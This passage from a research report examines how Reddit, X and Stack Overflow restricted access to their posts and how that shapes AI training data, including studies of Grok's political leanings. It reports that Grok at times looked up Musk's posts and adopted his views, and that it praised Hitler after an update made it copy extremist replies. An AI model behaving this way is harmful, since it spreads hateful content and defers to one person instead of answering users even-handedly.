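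Judge Trina Thompson agreed that Reddit's posts were the kind of work copyright covers, but found that every claim involved more than copying, such as broken access rules, strain on servers or false statements. She sent the case back to state court in an order signed on 28 March 2026, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026).

The order decides only where the case will be heard, not who should win. Some of its statements go beyond that question, including one that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound" by the user agreement, but they rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". He also agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping, a concession that may hurt Anthropic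 if the state court finds that the company accepted the agreement.

A win for Reddit could affect many other sites. If developers had to pay damages for breaking terms of service even when the copying was fair use, they would have a strong reason to follow the terms that restrict 45% of C4.

### The case against SerpApi and Perplexity

In October 2025 Reddit sued three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York, along with Perplexity, whose product answers questions with links to sources. Reddit says the data companies, unable to scrape Reddit itself, took its posts from Google's search results by disguising their programs as ordinary people. It says they accessed almost three billion results pages this way in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit relies on a US law against circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, although the measures in question belong to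 Google, which is not a party to the case.

Perplexity replied that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions and does not train foundation models on them. Critics who favour an open web object more broadly. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) points out that Reddit is suing over posts it doesn't own, taken from a site it doesn't run, and in Perplexity's case over what amounts to linking. If showing someone's text in search results behind a bot check makes it unlawful to collect, the same rule could apply to archives, researchers and new search engines. The critics accept that scrapers can burden websites but think technical limits are usually the right remedy.

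I think the objection is strongest against the legal theory and weaker as a defence of the data companies' conduct.

A federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the suit on 31 July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit can pursue its claims over posts taken from Google's results, but it still has to prove them, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Most recently, in November, Perplexity gave up trying to use the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit raised concerns about the firm's earlier work for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

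The case is more relevant to live search than to pretraining. Results pages usually show only a short extract of each post. These extracts can help a chatbot find and cite a thread, but they are a poor substitute for the full archive.

### Who reads, writes and votes

Reddit's users have always differed from the general public. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans while Reddit users were still posting the links later used for WebText, and published the results in *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016). Of the people who got news on Reddit, 71% were men and 59% were under 30. About 47% called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of all US adults.

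The audience has since grown and broadened. The share of US adults who used Reddit rose from 22% in Pew's 2023 survey to 26% by 2025. In 2023, 27% of men and 17% of women used the site. The difference by age was much larger, at 44% of adults under 30 and 3% of those aged 65 and over. These surveys cover only US adults, but more than half of Reddit's daily users are abroad. Particle.news reports 64 million daily users abroad and 51.6 million in the United States in the third quarter of 2025.

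Surveys of users are also an imperfect guide to who wrote the text, because most people who visit a forum never post and a few prolific members can write a large part of it. The people who vote are another group. A link needed only three points to enter WebText, GPT-2's training data, so a handful of voters in a small subreddit could add a page to it.

Even so, the age gap is large enough to suggest that when Reddit restricts access, a corpus loses text by younger adults in particular, and more by men than by women. The size of the loss depends on how the developer used Reddit. Removing Reddit from Dolma would cut 3% of the tokens and barely change everyone else's share. WebText used Reddit votes to select web pages, so replacing those voters with another group could have changed the entire corpus.

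### What the votes reward

If votes help choose training text, it matters what people vote for. Goyal and colleagues collected 16,000 comments that had scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, taking 100 from each of 80 popular subreddits in 2016 and 100 from each in 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment along with the one it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining its popularity. After grouping similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of the extracted values were present in the comments.

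Humour and relatability were valued in nearly every subreddit. The model detected humour in 42% of the comments and relatability in 48%, and in 2022 r/legaladvice was the only subreddit where it detected no humour. Other values varied more by subreddit. Comments on social issues such as corruption and fairness did well in 43 subreddits in 2016 and 25 in 2022, and inclusivity was a value in only 14.

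The researchers rated up to 5,000 comments per subreddit for politeness, agreement and supportiveness, combined the ratings into one measure of kindness, and tested whether it predicted a high score. Kinder comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in most of the subreddits with a statistically significant result (76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022). The exceptions in 2016 included r/science and r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals.

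"Values" in this study mostly means qualities of a comment, such as wit or clarity. These are very different from a model's default values, such as putting current tenants before new homes. GPT-4o's own biases may also have affected the results. It gave no value for 135 of the comments, most often because it classified them as offensive, although their communities had voted them into the top 5%.

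The findings show that filtering by votes and filtering by length can favor opposite kinds of comments. Concise comments did well in all 80 subreddits in 2016, but Dolma's 500-character minimum excludes nearly any one-line joke. A model trained on Dolma therefore learns from Reddit writing that is wordier, and probably more earnest, than what the site's members reward.

### Whether models recognise what a community likes

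Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit, but they can't necessarily tell what a given subreddit would approve of. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on games, science, politics, advice and general questions. Half the comments had scored in the top 5% for their subreddit and half in the bottom 70%, and a model had to tell which were which.

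The researchers measured success by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.62 at best, when it also saw a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.53 from the comment alone. A far smaller model averaged 0.74 after training on labelled examples from each subreddit. With simple instructions, the large models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued, often because they overlooked in-jokes, casual humour and first-hand experience.

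All the comments date from 2016 and early 2017, a period that Pushshift covered in full, so the large models had probably seen many of them in training. If so, training on a community's text was not enough for the models to identify its preferences when prompted. This weakens the assumption that a model trained without a forum's text would necessarily understand that forum less well, since its understanding may have been poor to begin with. The test is limited because a comment's score also depends on luck and on how early someone posts it, so no model could get close to 1. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026.

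### Who has the posts written since 2023

Open corpora mostly lack recent Reddit posts. Dolma's Reddit text stops in March 2023, and since mid-2024 Reddit has used robots.txt to disallow Common Crawl's crawler, which obeys such rules. A university or small company that builds a model from these sources gets Reddit text from the 2010s and early 2020s, along with quality filters based on it. Its training data may include thousands of arguments about rent caps from before the recent rise in rents and few from after it.

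Google and OpenAI have permission to train on new posts and probably have the most complete access of any developer. It is disputed whether Anthropic has any of these posts. Other developers could have obtained some through volunteers' archives, scraping or copies on other sites, at the risk of a lawsuit like the ones above. Since the closure, a developer's access has therefore depended on how much it can pay and how much legal risk it will accept. Developers who publish their training data are affected most, because Reddit can see what they used.

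Outsiders can't check the most important steps at the licensed companies, because neither publishes how many Reddit tokens its models train on, which subreddits they come from, or how its filters treat them. A licence also covers more than one use, so a company might rely on Reddit heavily for live answers and very little for pretraining. Questioning a model doesn't show how the company used Reddit, because a model that can describe a thread from 2025 may have trained on the thread, found it through a search, or drawn on a news article about it.

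## X: a platform that reserves its posts for its own models

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, withholds its posts from rival AI developers, whereas Reddit licenses its posts to AI companies. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and founded an AI developer, xAI, a few months later. X sells posts to app makers but forbids them to train large models on the text, while xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, on the same posts.

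### From free data to a ban on training

Twitter's API was free for most uses until 2023, and from 2021 academics could download up to 10 million posts a month for free, including old ones. OpenAI had a licence, for which it reportedly paid about $2 million a year. In December 2022 Musk said he had just learned of OpenAI's access and had paused it.

Twitter announced the end of the free API in February 2023 and published new prices in March. Developers who paid nothing could now do little more than publish posts. Those who paid $100 a month could read 10,000 posts a month, and packages for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month. The academic programme closed within months without a replacement.

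Scrapers could still copy posts from the public website. At the end of June 2023 Twitter began requiring an account to read anything, and on 1 July it limited how many posts each account could see in a day. The first limits were 6,000 for paying users, 600 for non-paying users and 300 for new accounts. Musk blamed the limits on heavy scraping by AI companies, and within hours he raised them to 10,000, 1,000 and 500. Twitter soon let visitors without an account open single posts again, but not search the site.

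X has also used its terms of service and lawsuits to try to stop scraping. In September 2023 it banned scraping without written permission, and its November 2024 terms set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day. In May 2024 a federal judge, William Alsup, dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. He held that X was trying to control the copying of text that belongs to its users, which is a matter for federal copyright law. Judge Thompson took a different view of similar claims in Reddit's case against Anthropic, so it is still unclear how far a platform can use its terms to stop copying.

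In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-share deal that valued X at $33 billion. X introduced its training ban on 4 June, according to *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train* (Vidonne, 2025). Vidonne thinks X wanted to protect the competitive value of its posts and might later sell exclusive access to them. The October 2025 version of the developer agreement (X, 2025) forbids using X's API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". The agreement defines neither kind of model, so it is unclear whether the ban covers the small classifiers used to filter pretraining corpora.

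The agreement has a provision for research under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data. These researchers may use X's posts only to study systemic risks in the EU, and only to the extent the law requires X to allow it. With few exceptions, they cannot share the posts outside their approved project, so nobody could publish a training corpus this way. Another clause forbids developers from profiling users by political affiliation, race or religion without X's written approval, which makes it harder to learn whose views the posts represent. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

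### What a post costs

In October 2025, X opened its trial of per-item API charges to more developers (Mehta, 2025, *X is testing a pay-per-use pricing model for its API*). It switched to this pricing in February 2026 and kept free access only for apps that serve the public good (Roboin, 2026, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*). The free plan had already shrunk to 100 reads a month. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, gives the earlier flat rates as $200 and $5,000.

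X now charges half a cent to read a post, and it caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. Anyone who wants more has to negotiate an enterprise contract. Customers who spend at least $200 in a billing cycle can get 10–20% of that spending back as credit for xAI's models.

The monthly maximum of 3 million posts therefore costs $15,000, about what all 6.25 billion items in Pushshift's archive would have cost at Reddit's 2023 price. The 850 million English tweets used to train BERTweet, a 2020 language model, contained 16 billion tokens, or about 19 per tweet. At that length, 3 million posts contain 57 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 100,000 times as large. Even without the training ban, a developer could not build a useful share of a pretraining corpus from X at these rates.

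### What xAI may use

X shares public posts and people's Grok conversations with xAI for training. It does this by default for US accounts, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), though users can opt out in their settings.

X has petitioned the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to end a privacy order at the close of 2026, sixteen years early. The FTC imposed the order in 2022, when it also fined Twitter $150 million for targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. X argues that the staff responsible have left, that compliance costs millions of dollars, and that lifting the order would protect free speech and is critical to American leadership in AI. The FTC opened the petition to public comment on 3 June 2026. Because the order doesn't ban AI training, ending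 it would do more to remove a check on how X handles personal data than to give xAI new text.

European regulators have restricted training more directly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the EU because X has its European base in Dublin. In August 2024, after the commission went to court, X agreed to stop training Grok on public posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August that year. In April 2025, the commission opened a wider inquiry into Grok's use of European posts.

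The latest dispute concerns Grok Bot, an AI agent from X that collected information about people other than its users. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training models on that information, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a report by Politico from November 2026. On 4 December the commission announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes such training as incompatible with EU data protection law. Because European rules are stricter, American posts may make up a larger share of what Grok learns from X than of X as a whole.

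### How much text other developers lost

Most open corpora held little Twitter text even before 2023. C4, Dolma and GPT-3's training mix had no separate Twitter source, so any posts in them came from general web crawls or from other sites that quoted them. The crawls captured few posts. Since late 2020, Twitter has sent visitors a nearly empty page and loaded the posts with a script, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Earlier posts were at most 280 characters long, so filters that drop short pages would have removed many of them.

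Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, seems to be a large exception. Half of its 780 billion training tokens were social media conversations in many languages. Google did not name the platforms, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from Twitter. The figure shows how heavily a developer may rely on such conversations when it has access to them.

The closure therefore removed little text from open corpora and barely changed other groups' shares of them. The larger loss was text that developers might have used later. For years, Twitter reported about 500 million posts a day. At BERTweet's average post length, that would be roughly 3.5 trillion tokens a year, more than half the size of Olmo 3's mix. Removing spam, copies and very short replies would shrink that total greatly, but X would still be one of the largest sources of recent conversation.

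Some old posts remain available. Archive Team, a volunteer group, saved a sample of Twitter's live stream for years, and BERTweet took most of its corpus from that sample. News articles also quote posts, but they more often quote politicians, celebrities and controversial posts, so an ordinary tenant's complaint about rent is far less likely to reach a model this way.

### Who writes on X now

The people who wrote those old posts differ from the people who use X today. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% of US adult users wrote 92% of tweets by US adults, and that 69% of this group were Democrats or leaned Democratic. A developer who trains on old archives therefore gets American political posts written mostly by Democrats.

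Since Musk bought X, its audience has moved to the right. In Pew's 2025 survey, 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats said they used X. Two years earlier, Democrats had been more likely to use it. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of Republican users who thought the site was mostly good for American democracy rose from 17% to 53%, while the share of Democratic users who thought so fell from 47% to 26%.

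These surveys count users, not posts, so a few prolific accounts could again be writing most of the posts. To measure that, researchers would need a large sample of posts linked to their authors' politics, which X's prices and terms now make expensive and legally risky to collect. Still, the shift is big enough that Twitter text from 2019 and X text from 2026 probably represent different communities. xAI has both and can decide how much of each to use, while other developers mostly have the older text.

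### How Grok answers political questions

Early tests found no difference between Grok's answers and those of models that had little access to X. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) covers a test of 24 models, including an early Grok, in which all gave mostly left-leaning answers. If Grok simply absorbed the opinions on X, its answers should have differed from the others.

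Later results conflict. In 2025, the software-testing company Promptfoo compared four models on a seven-point agreement scale. All four came out left of centre, with Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral (*Evaluating political bias in LLMs*). A June 2026 Washington Post analysis also found that every chatbot it tested leaned left, including Grok, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Three months earlier, Musk and X had advertised Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot, as Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*.

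*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok averaged −7.8, well to the right of the others. Grok's answers varied so much between scenarios that its true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −22 to +7, so the test can't show that Grok is right of centre.

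*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, from Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers combined each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. They asked six models to write each text in Swedish, using neutral, positive and negative wording, for a total of 24,717 requests per model. Another model then judged whether each text supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers averaged the results for the neutral requests on a scale from −2 to +2.

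Grok 4.3's pattern of support correlated with those of the other models at 0.63 on average, while each of the others averaged between 0.77 and 0.82. The largest gaps concerned migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
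| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

Part of this may reflect a tendency to agree. Grok wrote entirely supportive texts for most tasks on 50 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model, and most of the conservative positions on which it stood out were worded as things Sweden should do. But this tendency can't explain its opposition to a third legal gender. Overall, Grok's positions were about equally far from those of the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. The other five models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. People have also not yet fully checked the judging model's labels.

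*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, Grok's encyclopedia, with those in Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference, because Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative leaned further right. Biographies of Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra tilt.

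These studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. A model can choose moderate answers in a questionnaire and still write a one-sided speech. The studies also tested different versions of Grok, which xAI changes often. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

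### Training text, instructions or live search

The best-documented cause of these changes is the system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation. The New York Times used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under the prompt of 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

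The reporters changed only the instructions, not the training, so new training text can't explain the shift. Grok's business version, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. X posts had long been available for training Grok by then, so they had evidently not been enough to make it stand out on these questions.

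One of the July prompts told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. According to Fortune (2025), Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

X posts can also affect an answer without being used in training, because Grok can read them while it writes. When people asked Grok 4 about contested questions in July 2025, it sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts and then agreed with them. xAI appears to have stopped this by changing the system prompt, according to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*. In the same month, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI blamed an update that, for 16 hours, had made the bot copy the tone and views of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. In both cases the opinions came from X posts that Grok read while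 answering, and xAI could remove the effect without retraining the model.

In the Swedish results, Grok 4.3's positions on migration and gender more likely came from its training, either the pretraining corpus or post-training, than from prompts or search. Bruinsma and colleagues used Grok through a service for developers, and each request contained only the writing task, so xAI's instructions for the public chatbot on X probably did not apply. The study mentions no live search.

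Differences between versions of Grok suggest that post-training matters more than access to X. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with matched requests about 50 pairs of left-wing and right-wing topics, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism. It scored whether a model used similar rhetoric for both sides and was equally willing to help with both. Of the seven leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average, at 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, at 48.4%. The scores measure how evenly a model treats the two sides, not which side it favours. xAI had the same access to X for both models, so that access alone can't explain the gap.

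Phan and colleagues also showed that such a change can take little training. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 political prompts and rewarded balanced, helpful answers. Its average rose from 36% to 78%, above every leading model they tested. They cite earlier work by Rozado, who used light fine-tuning to move models to chosen points on the political spectrum. xAI has the means and apparently the intention to do something similar. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told workers who help train Grok to look out for "woke ideology".

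X posts may still have contributed. In June 2025 Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, and many did, though xAI has not published what it used. Experiments covered later in this report show that training text can change a model's political positions. To measure the contribution of X posts, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the posts and one without, and then give both the same post-training. xAI could do this, but X's developer terms forbid other companies from training a foundation model on the posts.

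## Stack Overflow: licensed answers and fewer new questions

Reddit and X can sell or withhold their users' posts because outsiders have no general licence to copy them. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has licensed everything its users write under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence, from the start. Anyone can copy and adapt this writing, even commercially, if they credit the author and share adaptations under the same licence. The company has still tried since 2023 to make AI developers pay for the text. But its users have almost stopped asking questions, so it has very little new text to sell or withhold.

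### What a question page records

Suppose a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a list in Python without changing its order. One person suggests a method that removes the duplicates but can scramble the order, and a commenter points this out. A second person posts a longer method that works. Years later, a third adds a one-line version that works only in newer releases of Python. Readers vote each answer up or down, other users edit answers to correct mistakes, and the programmer who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

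A Stack Overflow question page includes the failed method and the objection to it as well as the working method, which is all a manual would give. A model trained on many such pages can learn why one answer beat another. Developers decide how much of this material to keep. Meta drew 2% of the training mix for its first LLaMA model, in 2023, from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and sorted the answers to each question by score, which preserved their ranking. Keeping only the top answer would remove the failed methods and the objections to them.

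Votes are only a rough guide to quality because early answers have more time to collect them, and an accepted answer is one that satisfied the person who asked. The site's record is useful mainly because readers can run the code and report what happened. Readers can't test arguments about political questions, such as rent caps, in the same way, so we can learn little from this site about how models handle them.

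Training on Stack Overflow's data seems to help models answer technical questions. Stack Overflow (2024), which was selling the data at the time, published a chart in which training on it raised the quality of the open model MPT-30B's results from 14% to 31%.

### From open archive to conditional downloads

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question sites that also covers subjects such as mathematics, law and politics. For years the company published the whole network's text every quarter in a file called the data dump. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) lists the file's contents, including posts, votes, comments and edit histories, and encourages readers to build on them "any way you want".

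The founders saw the dump as protection against their own company. A user called "curious" on Meta, the network's discussion forum, collected their early statements. In one, a founder said that if a site filled with spam, people could use the latest download to start a clean version elsewhere.

On 28 March 2023 the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told a database engineer to stop uploading the dump to the Internet Archive. The engineer, who posts on Meta as AMtwo, later published part of the conversation. Chandrasekar had asked who was downloading the data, and AMtwo replied that nobody really knew, because the archive did not require a login.

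Users noticed in June, when the next dump did not appear. The company's chief technology officer said it had stopped the uploads until it could put "guardrails" in place against misuse by companies building language models. After users and its own engineers objected, the company promised to resume the uploads and said it would not restrict or charge "community members or other responsible users". In *The data dump diversion*, former employee jlericson (2023) pointed out that the pause came too late to affect ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021. AI developers could also still scrape the public pages.

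The company then sold access to Google and OpenAI under agreements announced in February and May 2024, respectively. According to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), OpenAI would use a paid interface called OverflowAPI to improve its models and show credited Stack Overflow answers inside ChatGPT.

In July 2024 the company ended the uploads to the Internet Archive and moved the dump to its own website, where users have to log in. They must also accept a statement, quoted in heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024), that the file is for their own use and for "projects that do not include training a large language model". Anyone who passes the data on for such training may lose access to future downloads. A user quoted in the same article complained that the company was still selling the data for generative AI and only wanted to stop AI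 companies from getting it free.

Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes further barriers, including robots.txt rules and limits on how fast visitors can fetch pages. It also describes a requirement that paying partners retrain their models without the data if they lose access. Most closures affect only future collection, but this requirement would also remove old text from a partner's models. Outsiders cannot check whether a partner complies, and developers who took the free dump before July 2024 made no such promise.

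Volunteers have restored much of the public access by downloading each new dump and uploading it to the Internet Archive. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) contains the network's text up to the end of 2025. In its notes, the volunteers accuse the company of adding fake entries to the dumps since June 2025, either as watermarks or to spoil the data for training, though they had found none in the December file. They keep a public list of the known fakes so that others can filter them out. *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps* reports that one user compared complete copies of several smaller sites and found no tampering beyond the added entries.

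The restrictions have therefore kept little text from model developers willing to use unofficial copies. They have more effect on developers that want a clean legal record or cannot risk training on fake posts.

### Whether the conditions fit the licence

Contributors, not the company, own the posts, and the critics' case rests on the licence those contributors gave. That licence, CC BY-SA, forbids anyone who passes the text on from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it. A promise not to train language models looks like such a term. On its *Stack Exchange* page, Archive Team also objects to the limits on commercial use and redistribution. AMtwo adds that Stack Overflow's terms of service place the dump under CC BY-SA, so the company would be breaking its own terms too.

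In the company's favour, the licence governs what people may do with a copy but doesn't oblige anyone to supply one. In the statement, the company threatens only to refuse future downloads, not to sue. This justifies refusing downloads better than it justifies requiring the promise, because the company still makes people agree to an extra restriction before they receive the text.

Stack Overflow's deals with AI developers have a legal basis separate from the Creative Commons licence. Its terms of service give it a permanent right to use users' posts commercially. It may therefore be able to sell the posts to OpenAI without meeting the licence's conditions, even if it can't add conditions to the public data dump.

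People also disagree about whether AI developers comply with the licence. In 2023 the company's head of community, Philippe Beaudette, said that language models were denying users the credit they were due, and that charging for the data would at least bring users some financial benefit. jlericson objected that paying the company does not credit the people who wrote the answers. A chatbot can credit them when it looks up a page and links to it, as OpenAI promised, but usually not when it answers from what it learned in training, because it has no record of which posts shaped the answer.

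If a court ruled that training is fair use, developers would need no licence and much of this would become irrelevant. When jlericson wrote in 2023, he knew of no court that had tested these questions.

### Users who tried to withdraw their answers

The OpenAI agreement angered many of the people whose answers it covered. Stack Overflow (2024) announced it on Meta, describing such partnerships as "another revenue stream" for community projects, and the post reached a score of −1,065. One user wrote that most language models don't credit their sources and asked whether the people who wrote the answers would be credited. Others said they would stop contributing, or would delete or deface their answers one by one.

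Some users removed their posts in protest, and the site treated this as vandalism. Werdmuller (2024), in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, relayed press reports of widespread bans. The Meta discussion mentions one user who received a seven-day suspension. Another user replied that this was standard practice and that the site had watched for mass deletions for years before the agreement. Stack Overflow's users could remove only their own posts, which other users could restore, whereas Reddit's moderators had been able to close whole forums in protest a year earlier.

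Deleting posts would have achieved little anyway, because contributors cannot revoke the Creative Commons licence and every earlier data dump still contained the posts. The protesters had more control over their future posts.

### The fall in activity after ChatGPT

By then, users were already writing much less. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared the site before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. But activity had been falling for years, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop ChatGPT caused.

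To separate the two, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian version and a Chinese counterpart, chosen because people in Russia and China had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because early ChatGPT was worse at mathematics than at programming.

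The researchers then estimated how much further weekly posts fell on Stack Overflow than on the comparison sites. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 5% elsewhere, Stack Overflow would have 0.70/0.95, or 74%, of the posts expected without ChatGPT, an estimated fall of 26%.

The paper's first version estimated an average fall of 16%, with the gap growing over time. In the version published in 2024, the fall reached 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too.

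The method assumes that all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends. A slump that affected only English-speaking programmers could make that assumption false. A change in company policy is a less likely explanation, because three of the four comparison sites belong to the same network as Stack Overflow.

### Question counts in 2026

The study ended in mid-2023, and most of the fall came later. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

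| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports that Stack Overflow users asked 969 questions in September 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month. The counts exclude deleted questions, and monthly counts change with the date of the query. For June 2026, for example, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and Cornelißen 1,705. Neither problem is large enough to change the trend.

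These counts suggest, as a rough comparison, that more questions went unwritten than came under the new download conditions. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of new questions fell by about 15% a year. Had that rate continued, users would have asked about 2.9 million questions from 2023 to 2025, but they asked only 1.3 million. The other 1.6 million questions and their answers were never written, so no archive or licence can supply them. The new download conditions affect only some of the questions asked between the start of 2024 and July 2026, which total fewer than 520,000, and volunteers have republished most of the affected questions.

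Strict moderation is the main alternative to ChatGPT as an explanation for the fall in new questions. Moderators and experienced users close questions they consider repetitive or unclear, which many beginners find hostile. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which ran into obstacles such as being closed, getting no response or being downvoted without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the steady decline to about June 2020 and says ChatGPT only sped it up. Some decline was also natural, because the site discourages duplicates and had already answered most common questions.

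These causes explain the slow decline better than the collapse. Critics had complained about moderation for years while users kept asking more than 1.3 million questions a year. Moderation may still have made the collapse worse, because people who disliked asking on the site had a good reason to leave once a chatbot could help them.

The company's restrictions may also have driven some writers away. AMtwo said in 2024 that users with high reputations had already stopped posting. But the restrictions can't explain the start of the collapse, which came before users learned of the paused dump in June 2023.

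### Which users and topics left

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions about the most widely used programming languages fell most. ChatGPT was probably trained on more text about those languages, so it could replace more of the answers. If the pattern continued, the questions people still ask are more often about rarer languages and unusual problems. Such problems would then appear more often in a corpus that includes recent posts than they do in programmers' work.

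The evidence is less consistent about whose activity fell. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, and no significant change in the votes that new posts received. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that the decline was concentrated among newer users. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports later research in which experts left too. Newer users may have left first and experts later, once there were few questions left to answer.

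Burtch and colleagues also looked at programmers' forums on Reddit and found no decline up to March 2023. They think stronger social ties kept people there. If so, some public discussion of programming survived on a site that has since closed to most AI developers.

None of these studies measured users' politics, nationality or income, so they can't show how the fall in new questions changed the representation of political, national or income groups. They also didn't examine models' default values.

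### Questions that moved into private chats

Many programmers now put their questions to a chatbot or a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code for them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Replying to reports that the site was dead, the company said that developers were also asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That may be true of individual users, but the site gets fewer than a thousand new questions a month, so it can't be receiving many advanced ones.

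On Stack Overflow, someone could find an answer two years after it was posted, along with a comment that it no longer worked in version 3. Cornelißen points out that an agent's answer stays in one person's chat history, and that five people on a team may ask the same question and get five slightly different answers. Strangers don't see the exchange, so they can't post a rival answer or point out a mistake.

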